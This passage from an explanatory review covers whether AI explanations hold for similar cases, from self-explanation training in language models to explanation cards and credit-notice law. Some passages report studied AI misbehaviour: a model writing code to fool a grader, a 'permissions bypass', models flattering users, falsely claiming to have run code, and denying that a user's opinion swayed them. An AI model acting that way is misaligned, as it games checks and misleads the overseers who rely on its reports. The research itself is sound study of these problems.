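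In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site. Gemma looked up the goals of the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions of the activations mentioned famous streamers, such as xqc, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer, that changing the default would have an effect. The descriptions may well have been accurate about the activations, but they didn't help the predictor work out what would change Gemma's behaviour.

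The paper suggests that the tools do better in auditing games because a trained-in quirk shows up as something unrelated to the prompt. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation. In ordinary use, the cause of a behaviour is usually in the conversation, along with many other things.

This test has limits, most of them noted in the paper. Anyone who can run the model could make the edit and see what happens, so they don't need a tool to predict the result. Tools matter most where no such check is possible, for example in deciding whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The predictors also couldn't alter activations, since that would come close to running the experiment, so the result doesn't cover tools that work by intervening. No one knows how high a perfect predictor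 could score, either.

In a shorter article with the same title, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. The activations may represent such behaviour more clearly than they represent simple mistakes. But a statement that a model "viewed the permissions bypass as legitimate" reassures people only if the model would have acted differently had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence".

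### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own transcripts, described an edit and trained the model to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions from investigations by Opus. They also had the much larger Qwen3.5-397B investigate itself and trained it on about 40,000 questions, to check that a model could learn without help from a stronger one.

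They then tested both models on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. In one set, users asked for a moral judgement and gave their own opinion. In the other, exam questions came with cues such as a professor's supposed answer. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer. Half of the correct answers were yes, and the accuracies here follow from the error rates in the paper:

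| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Every score rose, though by different amounts. The larger model still denied the influence of the user's opinion in 89% of the cases where that opinion had mattered. It ranked cases better than these figures suggest, but it answered yes too rarely.

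Both models also improved on new investigations, including some based on conversations from an automated safety-testing tool that had supplied no training data. On these, they did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had no training on their behaviour and only read the transcript, so the result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of the two, and the other predicted that model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did.

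*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite. It trained Qwen3.6-27B, in a separate "observer" role, to answer questions about the model's own behaviour, partly on data generated with CHIVE's method. The observer scored 0.907 at detecting problems such as flattery and false claims to have run code. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data, scored 0.684 and 0.647. However, most of these questions are about what the model has just done, while CHIVE's are about what an edit would change. The study also covers only one observed model and didn't assess the observer's free-form answers. Whether models have special access to the causes of their own behaviour remains unsettled.

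Training can also change the behaviour that a model is learning to describe, which would make its training data outdated. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this with planted cues. They trained Qwen3-8B on fixed records of how its earlier version had responded. They also penalised changes in its ordinary behaviour, but it still drifted a little. Where the old and new versions differed, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old version better.

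### From predicting to explaining

A yes/no prediction is useful only to someone who already suspects a cause. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to answer open-ended questions about why they had behaved as they did, using CHIVE's full reports as examples. The results were weaker and mixed.

With planted hints, the larger model's accuracy at reporting whether the hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%. The smaller model didn't improve. After training, it attributed its answer to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had affected the answer, but also in 82% of those where it hadn't.

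On new investigations, the researchers measured counterfactual simulatability by giving the explanations to five predictors of varying ability. Before training, the models' explanations didn't help any of the predictors. After training, the explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific edits that often would not have worked.

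The untrained models' result differs from that of Mayne and colleagues, who found that explanations from all 18 of their models improved predictions. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues mostly asked for decisions about tabular records, where a few listed features could matter, whereas CHIVE selects surprising behaviour in long, messy conversations. CHIVE therefore can't show how good explanations are on average, but surprising behaviour is also what people most want explained. For example, a hospital's AI system might explain its usual, sensible advice well but explain strange advice less well.

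Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, found a similar gap between detecting an influence and mentioning it. They inserted single words into questions and trained models on examples to say whether each word had changed their answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between its replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54. But when asked to explain their answers, the trained models usually failed to mention the influential words.

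Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy, worked better. The researchers rewarded explanations that mentioned the inserted word if it had changed the answer and left it out if it had not. This brought the correlation between influence and mention to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers labelled which words were influential before training and didn't update the labels, so part of the gain may come from changes in the models' decisions. Llama also became slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion (a correlation of 0.18), but Qwen did not. Training on opinions didn't help either model with inserted words.

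### Why success with planted cues may not carry over

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared planted cues with more varied changes under the same training method. A model wrote out its reasoning before answering a question, and a second model used that reasoning to predict the first model's answer to an altered question. Training reinforced reasoning that led to correct predictions. When the reasoning misled the second model, the first model rewrote it and trained on the improved version.

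One user asked whether it had been wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also answered no. Its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but not the opinion's influence on the answer. After training, the model first argued that most people would say yes, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view. It still flattered the user, but a reader could now predict how it would have answered if the user hadn't given an opinion.

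With cues like this one, a combined measure of how well the predictor recognised influenced and uninfluenced answers rose by about 35 points. The gain carried over to cues and datasets not used in training. When the alterations were more varied, such as asking which thing is least likely instead of most likely, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, that rise came from the model's answers becoming more consistent, and its reasoning became no more informative. On a fifth dataset, a broad set of exam questions, accuracy didn't rise.

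The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Hase and Potts chose varied questions on which the predictor's own answer differed from the model's, which made the model's answers hard to predict. Some questions may also have been too remote for the original reasoning to cover. But the benefit of training was narrow even among planted cues. The combined measure rose from 34% to 72% for cues that recommended an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that warned against one. Training on either planted cues or varied questions also did not help with the other.

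Doi and colleagues (December 2025) trained models to name the most important word in a text, blank it out, or replace a word to reverse their answer. A model trained to name the important words in tweets also got better at replacing them. It improved at naming important words in new tasks too, by 7 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4 on news headlines. Models trained to blank out or replace words mostly did not improve on new tasks.

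For their training examples, Doi and colleagues found the most influential word in each text by blanking out each word in turn and measuring the effect on the model's confidence. For the larger model, blanking out the most influential word reversed the answer for only about 30% of tweets, compared with 13% or fewer for the model's own choices. In most tweets, blanking out a single word could not reverse the answer. Training the models on correct answers to the tasks instead brought little or no improvement, so the gains came from the explanations and not from extra practice.

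### A skill that carries over and an explanation that carries over

When researchers write that self-explanation training "generalizes", they usually mean that a model can answer questions about new transcripts. Each question is still about an edit to the transcript the model is given. A model could learn to predict the effect of every edit to the randomNum script and to some other program, even though the explanation about "max" and "min" was true only of the randomNum script. Similarly, a hospital's system might correctly predict how it would respond to changes in any patient's record, including that of the patient with the gunshot wound. This would be valuable, but "too frail" still wouldn't be a good guide to that patient's case.

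Finding an explanation's scope requires applying it to new cases, which CHIVE's investigators sometimes did. One model was converting a user's code to MATLAB, a programming language, and replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The investigator's explanation was that the model plots sine waves by default in MATLAB. The same thing happened with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript, so a user could recognise when the explanation applies.

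*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to give explanations that also hold for similar requests. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to state a rule for how it handles a category of requests. For requests involving discrimination, its stated rule was not to respond to those that invoked stereotypes, but it then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers. In one version of the training, the researchers rewarded rules that fitted the model's actual responses and tried to keep those responses the same.

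To test each rule, another model wrote one new request that Llama should refuse under the rule and one that it should accept. Before training, Llama refused 36% of the requests that its rules implied it would refuse. Afterwards it refused 92%, and it still accepted 99% of those that its rules allowed. On a separate set of 400 requests close to the line between harmful and harmless, the normalized simulatability gain rose from −0.09 to 0.81. These rules describe whole categories of requests, so the result doesn't show that a model can state the right scope for its reason in a single case.

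The training also needed cases on both sides of the rule. Pres and colleagues found that models often settled on principles such as "be safe", which fit almost any response and predict very little. Qwen3-8B complied with most requests, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one because there were too few refusals to tell them apart. A hospital would have the same problem if it trained its system's explanations only on frail patients whom the system had refused. The rule "we refuse frail patients" would fit those records as well as a rule with an exception for emergencies.

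## How people apply an explanation to other cases

Even if a system's explanation included an exception for emergencies to its rule about frail patients, a manager could ignore the exception. Whether an explanation meets the stronger reading of local counterfactual faithfulness therefore depends on people as well as software. In the earlier studies with students, LIME's explanations of answers about a picture and GPT-4's explanations of its own answers both made people more confident without making them much more accurate.

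### What readers add to an explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed predictions of whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease to 200 UK adults, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models were simple enough for the researchers to verify every explanation, so unfaithful explanations couldn't have caused the participants' mistakes.

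Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each about a different person and disease. For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, one chart showed how a person's result would change with their body mass index and blood glucose. The right answer to the statement that these were the most influential of the model's seven features was "cannot infer", because the chart didn't show whether they were.

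| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Recognised what it didn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of two features for one person | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance of each feature to the model overall | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The whole model | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the regression coefficients in the paper. For three of the four explanations, people recognised the gaps less often than the 33% expected from random guessing. They most often read too much into the two kinds of explanation they understood best. With the importance scores and with the whole model, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw a conclusion.

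Participants in this study did not have to predict another patient's result. Their mistake with the counterfactual and the two-feature chart was to assume that the features shown were the most important ones. A surgeon who made that mistake about frailty might well expect it to decide emergency cases too, but the study didn't measure how often people do this. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues studied how people without technical training come to understand a whole model from explanations of single predictions. According to Xuan and colleagues' summary, participants drew general conclusions from local explanations and overestimated how much they had understood.

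People may also be confused when explanations of similar cases differ. LIME can display the reasons for a prediction as ranges, such as a glucose level between two values. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), most of the confusion among LIME users arose because these ranges varied between cases that the model had put in the same class, and nobody had told the users why. They had apparently expected the ranges from one case to apply to the next.

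*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) came closer to testing how people apply an explanation to altered cases. It asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros over 26 months. A quarter received no explanation, and another quarter received counterfactuals giving the loan amount and the duration at which the decision would change. The others saw either each factor's contribution to the refusal, calculated by a method based on Shapley values, or a full points system that let them work out the decision themselves.

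Participants rated how well they could predict the algorithm's decision on another application, from 1 to 7. They then answered two questions about changing the amount or duration, and two about changing other facts, such as owning life insurance instead of a car. The table gives the averages:

| Explanation | Felt able to predict (1–7) | Correct on amount and duration (out of 2) | Correct on other facts (out of 2) |
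|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.36 | 1.05 | 0.56 |
| Contribution of each factor | 4.31 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Points system | 5.02 | 1.36 | 1.22 |

The counterfactuals doubled people's scores on the changes they covered. On other changes, people given counterfactuals felt better able to predict the algorithm than people given no explanation, but did worse (p = 0.02 for both differences). John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention away from the other facts.

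However, participants could also answer "I don't know", which scored the same as a wrong answer. Anyone who noticed that the counterfactuals didn't cover life insurance, and sensibly declined to guess, would have lowered the average. The rise in how able participants felt makes this less likely to fully explain the result, but the averages can't rule it out. The points system also explained a different model from the other two explanations, although John-Mathews chose a case that both models treated alike.

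### Adjusting an example to fit the new case

Some tools explain a prediction by showing similar past cases and leave the user to account for the differences. Property valuers account for differences more systematically. They take the sale prices of similar houses, called comparables, and adjust each price for how that house differs from the one they are valuing. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had software make these adjustments, using an AI model's predictions to set the value of each difference.

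In one example, the house to be valued had 910 square feet of living space. A similar house with 1,180 square feet had sold for $600,000. The software first reduced the living space to 910 square feet, which took $76,800 off the price. Improving the condition by one grade added $2,800, and moving the house slightly closer to the city centre added $44,800, for an adjusted price of $570,700. The software adjusted the price of a second house from $710,000 to $662,300 in the same way. The average of the two adjusted prices, weighted by similarity, was $620,200.

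Showing the steps lets a user question them. The third step moved the house only about 80 metres, so an adjustment of $44,800 seems far too large. Either the model treats location strangely or the adjustment is wrong. A user who saw only the final price would not have noticed either problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 330 people recruited online, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of four versions: unadjusted examples, examples with a simple formula fitted to them, examples adjusted at fixed rates, or examples adjusted step by step as above. People who saw the step-by-step version made smaller errors than the other three groups (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges for their estimates (p = 0.0008). The other three groups did about equally well. The paper reports significance tests but not standardised effect sizes, so the benefit is hard to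 compare with those in other studies.

The participants were estimating real prices and salaries, which can differ a lot from the AI's predictions. For the 910-square-foot house, the AI predicted $504,600, well below the $620,200 that the adjusted examples suggested. The experiment therefore shows that adjusted examples help people value houses, but not that they help people predict the AI. In a separate test without people, the adjusted examples matched the AI's predictions more closely than the alternatives did.

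The adjustments may also help people recognise when an example stops being relevant. One of five property professionals whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed said that a very large adjustment suggests the houses aren't similar enough. Similarly, if turning the 84-year-old's record into that of the 30-year-old with a gunshot wound took a dozen large adjustments, the surgeon would have good reason to set the first explanation aside.

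### A condition that stops being enough

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* describes how a loan applicant could do what an explanation suggests and still be turned down. She is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so that her balance will reach $14,000 when she is 34.

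The bank's statement may be true of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has a balance of $14,000. But when the applicant reapplies, she will be two years older and earn more. She is assuming that the suggestion will still hold despite these changes. If she saves more than $14,000 to be safe, she is also assuming monotonicity, meaning that a higher balance can't count against her.

Neither assumption has to be true. The paper gives a real example of a model made of 20 decision trees and trained on Californian income data. Its decision boundary is so jagged that working more hours can turn a favourable prediction back into an unfavourable one. A bank might avoid such a model, but the applicant can't tell from the explanation whether the bank has done so.

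If the model could be any continuous function, knowing its output for one altered case gives us no information about its outputs for other cases, because a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points. The paper proves that a counterfactual becomes informative, in a precise sense, if it comes with a region in which it is stable. That region can be tiny, so the applicant needs to know its size.

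### What an explanation card contains

The paper proposes that whoever provides an explanation should attach a card stating how far it applies. Its sample card, based on old German credit data, tells an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The card says this will work as long as the applicant has more than 100 marks in savings and doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. It also says that similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings, are refused for the same reason and would need the same change.

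The last statement is a claim about similar cases with an explicit scope. Let x₀ be the applicant, x_C the altered case that the bank suggests, f(x) the model's score for a case x, and t the score needed for a loan. The claim is that for every case x within stated limits,

f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀))

The claim is that the model now refuses everyone within the limits and would accept each of them after the same change. It doesn't cover anyone outside the limits.

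For a decision tree, the provider can check this exactly. A tree uses a series of cutoffs to sort cases into groups, and everyone in a group gets the same decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the altered case falls in an accepted group of people who have a balance over $12,000 and earn $45,000 to $54,000. The suggested change adds $10,000 to the balance, so it would get anyone in that income range with over $2,000 accepted. Suppose also that the applicant is currently in a refused group of people who have less than $5,000 and earn $40,000 to $60,000. The card's scope is the overlap between the people in this refused group and those the change would get accepted, which is people who have $2,000 to $5,000 and earn $45,000 to $54,000.

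The applicant falls within these limits today, but her plan to earn $55,000 would take her outside the accepted group. A card would have shown her that the suggestion holds only up to $54,000. She might still get the loan at $55,000, since the model could also accept people in the neighbouring group, but the card doesn't guarantee it. It also can't guarantee that the bank will still be using the same model in two years.

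The paper also presents a card for doctors. The card uses SHAP, a standard method based on Shapley values that splits a prediction into one contribution from each feature. A doctor may see from a chart that age contributes more to the predicted risk of heart disease in older patients, and conclude that a 43-year-old patient's predicted risk would rise with age. This can be wrong because changing the age can also change the contributions of other features. In one of the paper's examples, the contribution shown in the chart rises with age while the patient's predicted risk falls.

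To check, the provider takes the 50 patients most similar to this one, varies each patient's age within the range found in that group, and records how the predictions change. The card shows the largest and smallest changes as two lines around the chart. If the lines are far apart, the doctor shouldn't use the chart to judge how a different age would change the prediction.

The paper leaves the question of whether cards reduce misunderstandings to future research. The results of Xuan and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do, because their participants misread the content of the counterfactual itself almost half the time, and a card adds several more conditions.

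### A reason that is true of the model but wrong for the patient

A card can make an explanation's scope accurate, but the model's reasoning may still be inappropriate for some people within that scope. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue from people's habits and basic health history. The model rates Yaojun, a vegan patient, as high risk. The explanation is that he would not have had this result if he weren't vegan. The pattern is generally reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue.

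But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. Patients with thalassemia tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue doesn't apply to him. The explanation is still true of the model, which would have given him a lower risk if he had eaten meat. If his record doesn't mention the thalassemia, the model can't distinguish him from an otherwise identical vegan without it. The two are as similar as possible by any measure based on their records, even though the usual link applies to only one of them.

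The example shows that the model's reason doesn't apply to Yaojun, but it doesn't show that the prediction is wrong. Thalassemia often causes anaemia and tiredness, so he may still be at high risk. A doctor who accepted the model's reason might give him the wrong advice, such as taking iron.

Huang and Grote use the case to examine contestability, which they define as giving people information they can use to support a demand that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, not prove that the decision was wrong. Suppose the model is right for 95% of patients. Yaojun has to argue that he is probably among the other 5%. The explanation helps by showing which pattern the model applied to him, but he also needs to know about iron, anaemia and thalassemia to make that argument.

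A single counterfactual may be true but unhelpful. For example, a job applicant who suspects discrimination may be told only that a doctorate would have got them an interview. Even testing race and gender separately may not be enough, because the system might still reject the applicant if either one were changed, but accept them if both were changed to make them a white man. Each further attribute roughly doubles the number of combinations to check. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage because its record of their debts is wrong, showing them the record would reveal the error more reliably than a counterfactual would.

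Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the subject and the law. This would reduce the need to guess how far an explanation extends, since an applicant could ask about an income of $55,000. They limit the questions because someone who could ask any number might be able to reconstruct the model or infer private information. The proposal would also cost money, and they leave open how much is acceptable.

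### What people ought to be told

The argument that institutions should provide explanation cards and case workers doesn't depend only on how often people misread explanations. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, argues that explanations matter to people mainly as evidence of whether a decision was fair. On this view, a refused applicant should learn which changes within their control would have led to a better decision, and that changing irrelevant attributes, such as race, would not have. Both concern altered versions of the applicant's own case, so Leben's proposal requires local counterfactuals rather than a description of the whole model.

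Selective explanations are dangerous even when everything in them is true. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender who tells a woman that she would have received a loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for much less. The lender leaves out that she would also have received it if she had been a man. Leben's second requirement would rule out this omission, although Huang and Grote's example suggests that the lender would also have to test combinations of attributes.

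Martens and colleagues also warn that explanations can create an illusion of understanding. This agrees with what John-Mathews measured, but Martens and colleagues make an argument and do not report a new experiment.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as one for assessing creditworthiness. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, the organisation must give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making and of the decision's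 main elements. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right.

A refused loan applicant could therefore be covered. The 84-year-old might not be, because a system that advises surgeons may count as a medical device, and the Act deals with AI in medical devices under Annex I instead.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in 2026 postponed Articles 8 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those built into Annex I products. Article 86 is not among those articles, so the right it grants may already be in force. If so, banks have to explain decisions before their software suppliers have to meet Article 13, which requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output and "use it appropriately".

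Article 86 concerns the decision that the person received. It doesn't require a counterfactual or a statement of which similar cases the explanation covers. One could argue that an explanation isn't "meaningful" if the applicant can't tell which other cases it applies to, and the paper on explanation cards suggests that cards could help organisations meet the duty. But a bank could probably comply by telling the 32-year-old that her low balance was the main element of its decision, without saying whether $14,000 would still be enough when she is 34.

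## How to test where an explanation stops applying

To tell the 32-year-old how far its explanation applies, the bank would need a test it can trust. Such tests are hard to check because, as *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes, there is no gold standard for faithfulness when a model's true reasons are unknown.

### Testing the tests

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, got around this problem by planting the reasons. They edited a model's knowledge to make two versions, for example one in which Berlin is the capital of France and one in which London is. Both versions should answer no when someone asks whether Paris is the capital. "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second. When a metric assesses the first version, it should score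 this explanation above the one about London. The researchers measured

diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score

A metric that gave out scores at random would get 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tried seven metrics on two fairly small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using four kinds of question. In the main experiments, they edited the models by adding the new facts to the prompt, and used ready-made explanations that matched the edits. The table gives some of the results for reasoning that comes before the answer:

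| What the metric does | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Multi-step questions, Qwen | Multi-step questions, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adds mistakes to the reasoning | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrases the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
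| Compares which input words influenced the reasoning and the answer | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

No metric was significantly better than chance for both models on every kind of question. Paraphrasing came closest, with scores above 0.5 in all eight comparisons, five of them statistically significant. Replacing the reasoning with dots worked well for Qwen on fact-checking but usually favoured the wrong explanation for Gemma. No metric clearly beat chance on the multi-step questions, but the test included only 200 of them, so it could have missed a small advantage.

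Two metrics for explanations written after the answer did far worse. The inserted-word test scored 0.000 throughout, and simulatability scored between 0.005 and 0.077. These results understate how well the metrics work, because ties earn no credit, and metrics with only a few possible scores often give both explanations in a pair the same score. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced yes/no scores with continuous ones for the dots metric, its result for Qwen on fact-checking rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

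Their simulatability test also asked an observer to predict only the answer the model had already given, which was the same for both versions of the model. The two versions should answer differently on a new question, such as whether Berlin is the capital of France, and the explanations would help an observer predict that difference. The near-zero scores are therefore not evidence against tests that use similar cases.

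The edits didn't always work. A successfully edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This happened for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but fewer than half of the analogy pairs, so the scores on analogies are hard to interpret.

A hospital could check its own test the same way, by instructing one copy of the system to refuse planned surgery to frail patients and another to refuse it to anyone over eighty. If the hospital can't tell from the test which copy the explanation "too frail" describes, it has no reason to trust the test on the real system.

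### What a criterion takes an explanation to claim

A test can work well and still check a different claim from the one that readers take from the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness criterion down into three choices: which altered cases to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They write this as

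Faith(e; x, s) = A[ ℓ(ω; s) ], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x is the case, and s is the model's score for its decision, such as the probability of refusal. Each ω is a comparison with an altered case, and ν sets how often the tester uses each one. ℓ is the rule for assessing the model's response, and A combines the assessments, usually by averaging them.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing criteria in this form and sorted them into three groups. The frailty explanation would mean something different under each group. Under one, it would be a forecast of how much the probability of refusal changes when someone alters the record. Under another, it would mean that removing the frailty lowers that probability. Under the last, it would mean that frailty alone keeps the probability high, or that altering everything else makes little difference.

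They argue that these criteria all judge accuracy by how the model responds when its input changes. The criteria disagree because requiring an explanation to be faithful leaves open what the explanation claims. More careful measurement can't settle that, so whoever chooses a criterion has to justify it by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. The analysis covers importance scores and highlighted parts of an input, but a sentence such as "The patient is too frail" leaves at least as much open about what it claims.

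### Adverse action notices in the United States

Shanklin and colleagues apply this idea to adverse action notices. When a US lender refuses credit, it must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements this duty, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

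In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made by complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025 and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but the duty remains.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It compares the refused applicant with an approved reference profile and uses a form of Shapley values to divide the difference in their risk scores among factors such as credit history. Shapley values average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

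This procedure leaves the choice of reference profile open. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a profile that was better than most applicants on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a profile close to the line between refusal and approval, because the notice is supposed to show where the applicant fell short. One of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Explanations should also be tested locally because a comparison with an ideal borrower may single out factors that had little to do with why an applicant narrowly missed approval.

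The other difficult choice is how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

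Suppose the applicant missed approval by 3.5. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would have reversed the decision, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that figure. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone wouldn't always work either. If a penalty applies whenever *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule.

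### A combined test

The following test combines parts of several studies. It is a synthesis, not a published standard.

Before seeing any results, the hospital writes down what the explanation claims and which patients it covers. It might write, "For patients over 75 with this illness who are considering this planned operation, the system refuses those with a frailty score of 6 or more and accepts otherwise identical patients with a score of 3 or less." This makes no claim about scores of 4 and 5. The hospital also fixes the lowest acceptable accuracy and how it will measure the distance between patients, so that the system's developer can't later dismiss a patient who contradicts the explanation as dissimilar.

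If nobody knows the explanation's scope yet, the hospital can search for it with one set of patients and test it with another. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that automates such a search for models that use numerical data. The program samples cases from a region around the original and checks how well the explanation predicts the model's output for each one. It tries a larger region if the explanation is accurate enough for every sampled case, and a smaller one otherwise. Sampling can miss a failure, so the result is only probable.

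On a credit dataset, Dhurandhar and colleagues compared each original explanation with new explanations of other cases. On average, 85% of the five most important features matched for cases inside the region and 77% for random cases outside it. This modest difference reflects how similar the explanations were, not how often someone would make a wrong prediction. The experiments used tabular and image data and did not test language models.

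The next step is to choose test cases at several distances. Some should be inside the scope, some just outside it, and some far outside it. For example, a patient like the original who needs the operation urgently would be just outside. The groups shouldn't overlap, since close cases in a distant group would hide a fall in accuracy. Each group should include both real and edited records.

An outside auditor who can't choose the cases may never see enough that fall within an explanation's scope to test it. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) treat a local explanation as a region of cases and a simple rule that predicts the model's decisions there. They prove that if an auditor sees only the decisions and explanations for a random sample of cases, the number of cases needed to check the explanations is roughly inversely proportional to the region's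 share of all cases. If the region covers one patient in a thousand, the auditor would need about 100,000 records to find 100 patients inside it.

Regions can be much smaller than that. In one artificial example with d features, a simple linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all cases. With ten features, that is about one case in 20,000. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. If auditors could submit their own test cases, they would at least not have to wait for rare patients.

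The test cases should include some changes that are irrelevant to the explanation as well as ones that should affect the advice. If frailty was the deciding factor, lowering the frailty score from 7 to 3 should reverse the advice, but rewording the record or changing the day of admission should not. Without the irrelevant changes, the explanation could appear to be confirmed even if the system reacts to almost any edit.

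The hospital should run every record several times, because a language model may give different advice on different runs. It can then compare each prediction with the system's most common answer and report how often that answer occurred. Mayne and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful explanation would mention this uncertainty, but they never saw one that did.

One group of observers then predicts the advice for each test case with the explanation, and another group predicts it without. Both groups should see the original patient's record and the decision, because the decision is informative even without a reason. In one comparison, Mayne and colleagues removed this information from the predictors that had no explanation. Explanations then seemed to help most for the smallest Qwen 3 model, which had scored lowest in the main experiment. That model gave the same answer to almost every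 question, so a predictor could learn a lot from seeing a single answer.

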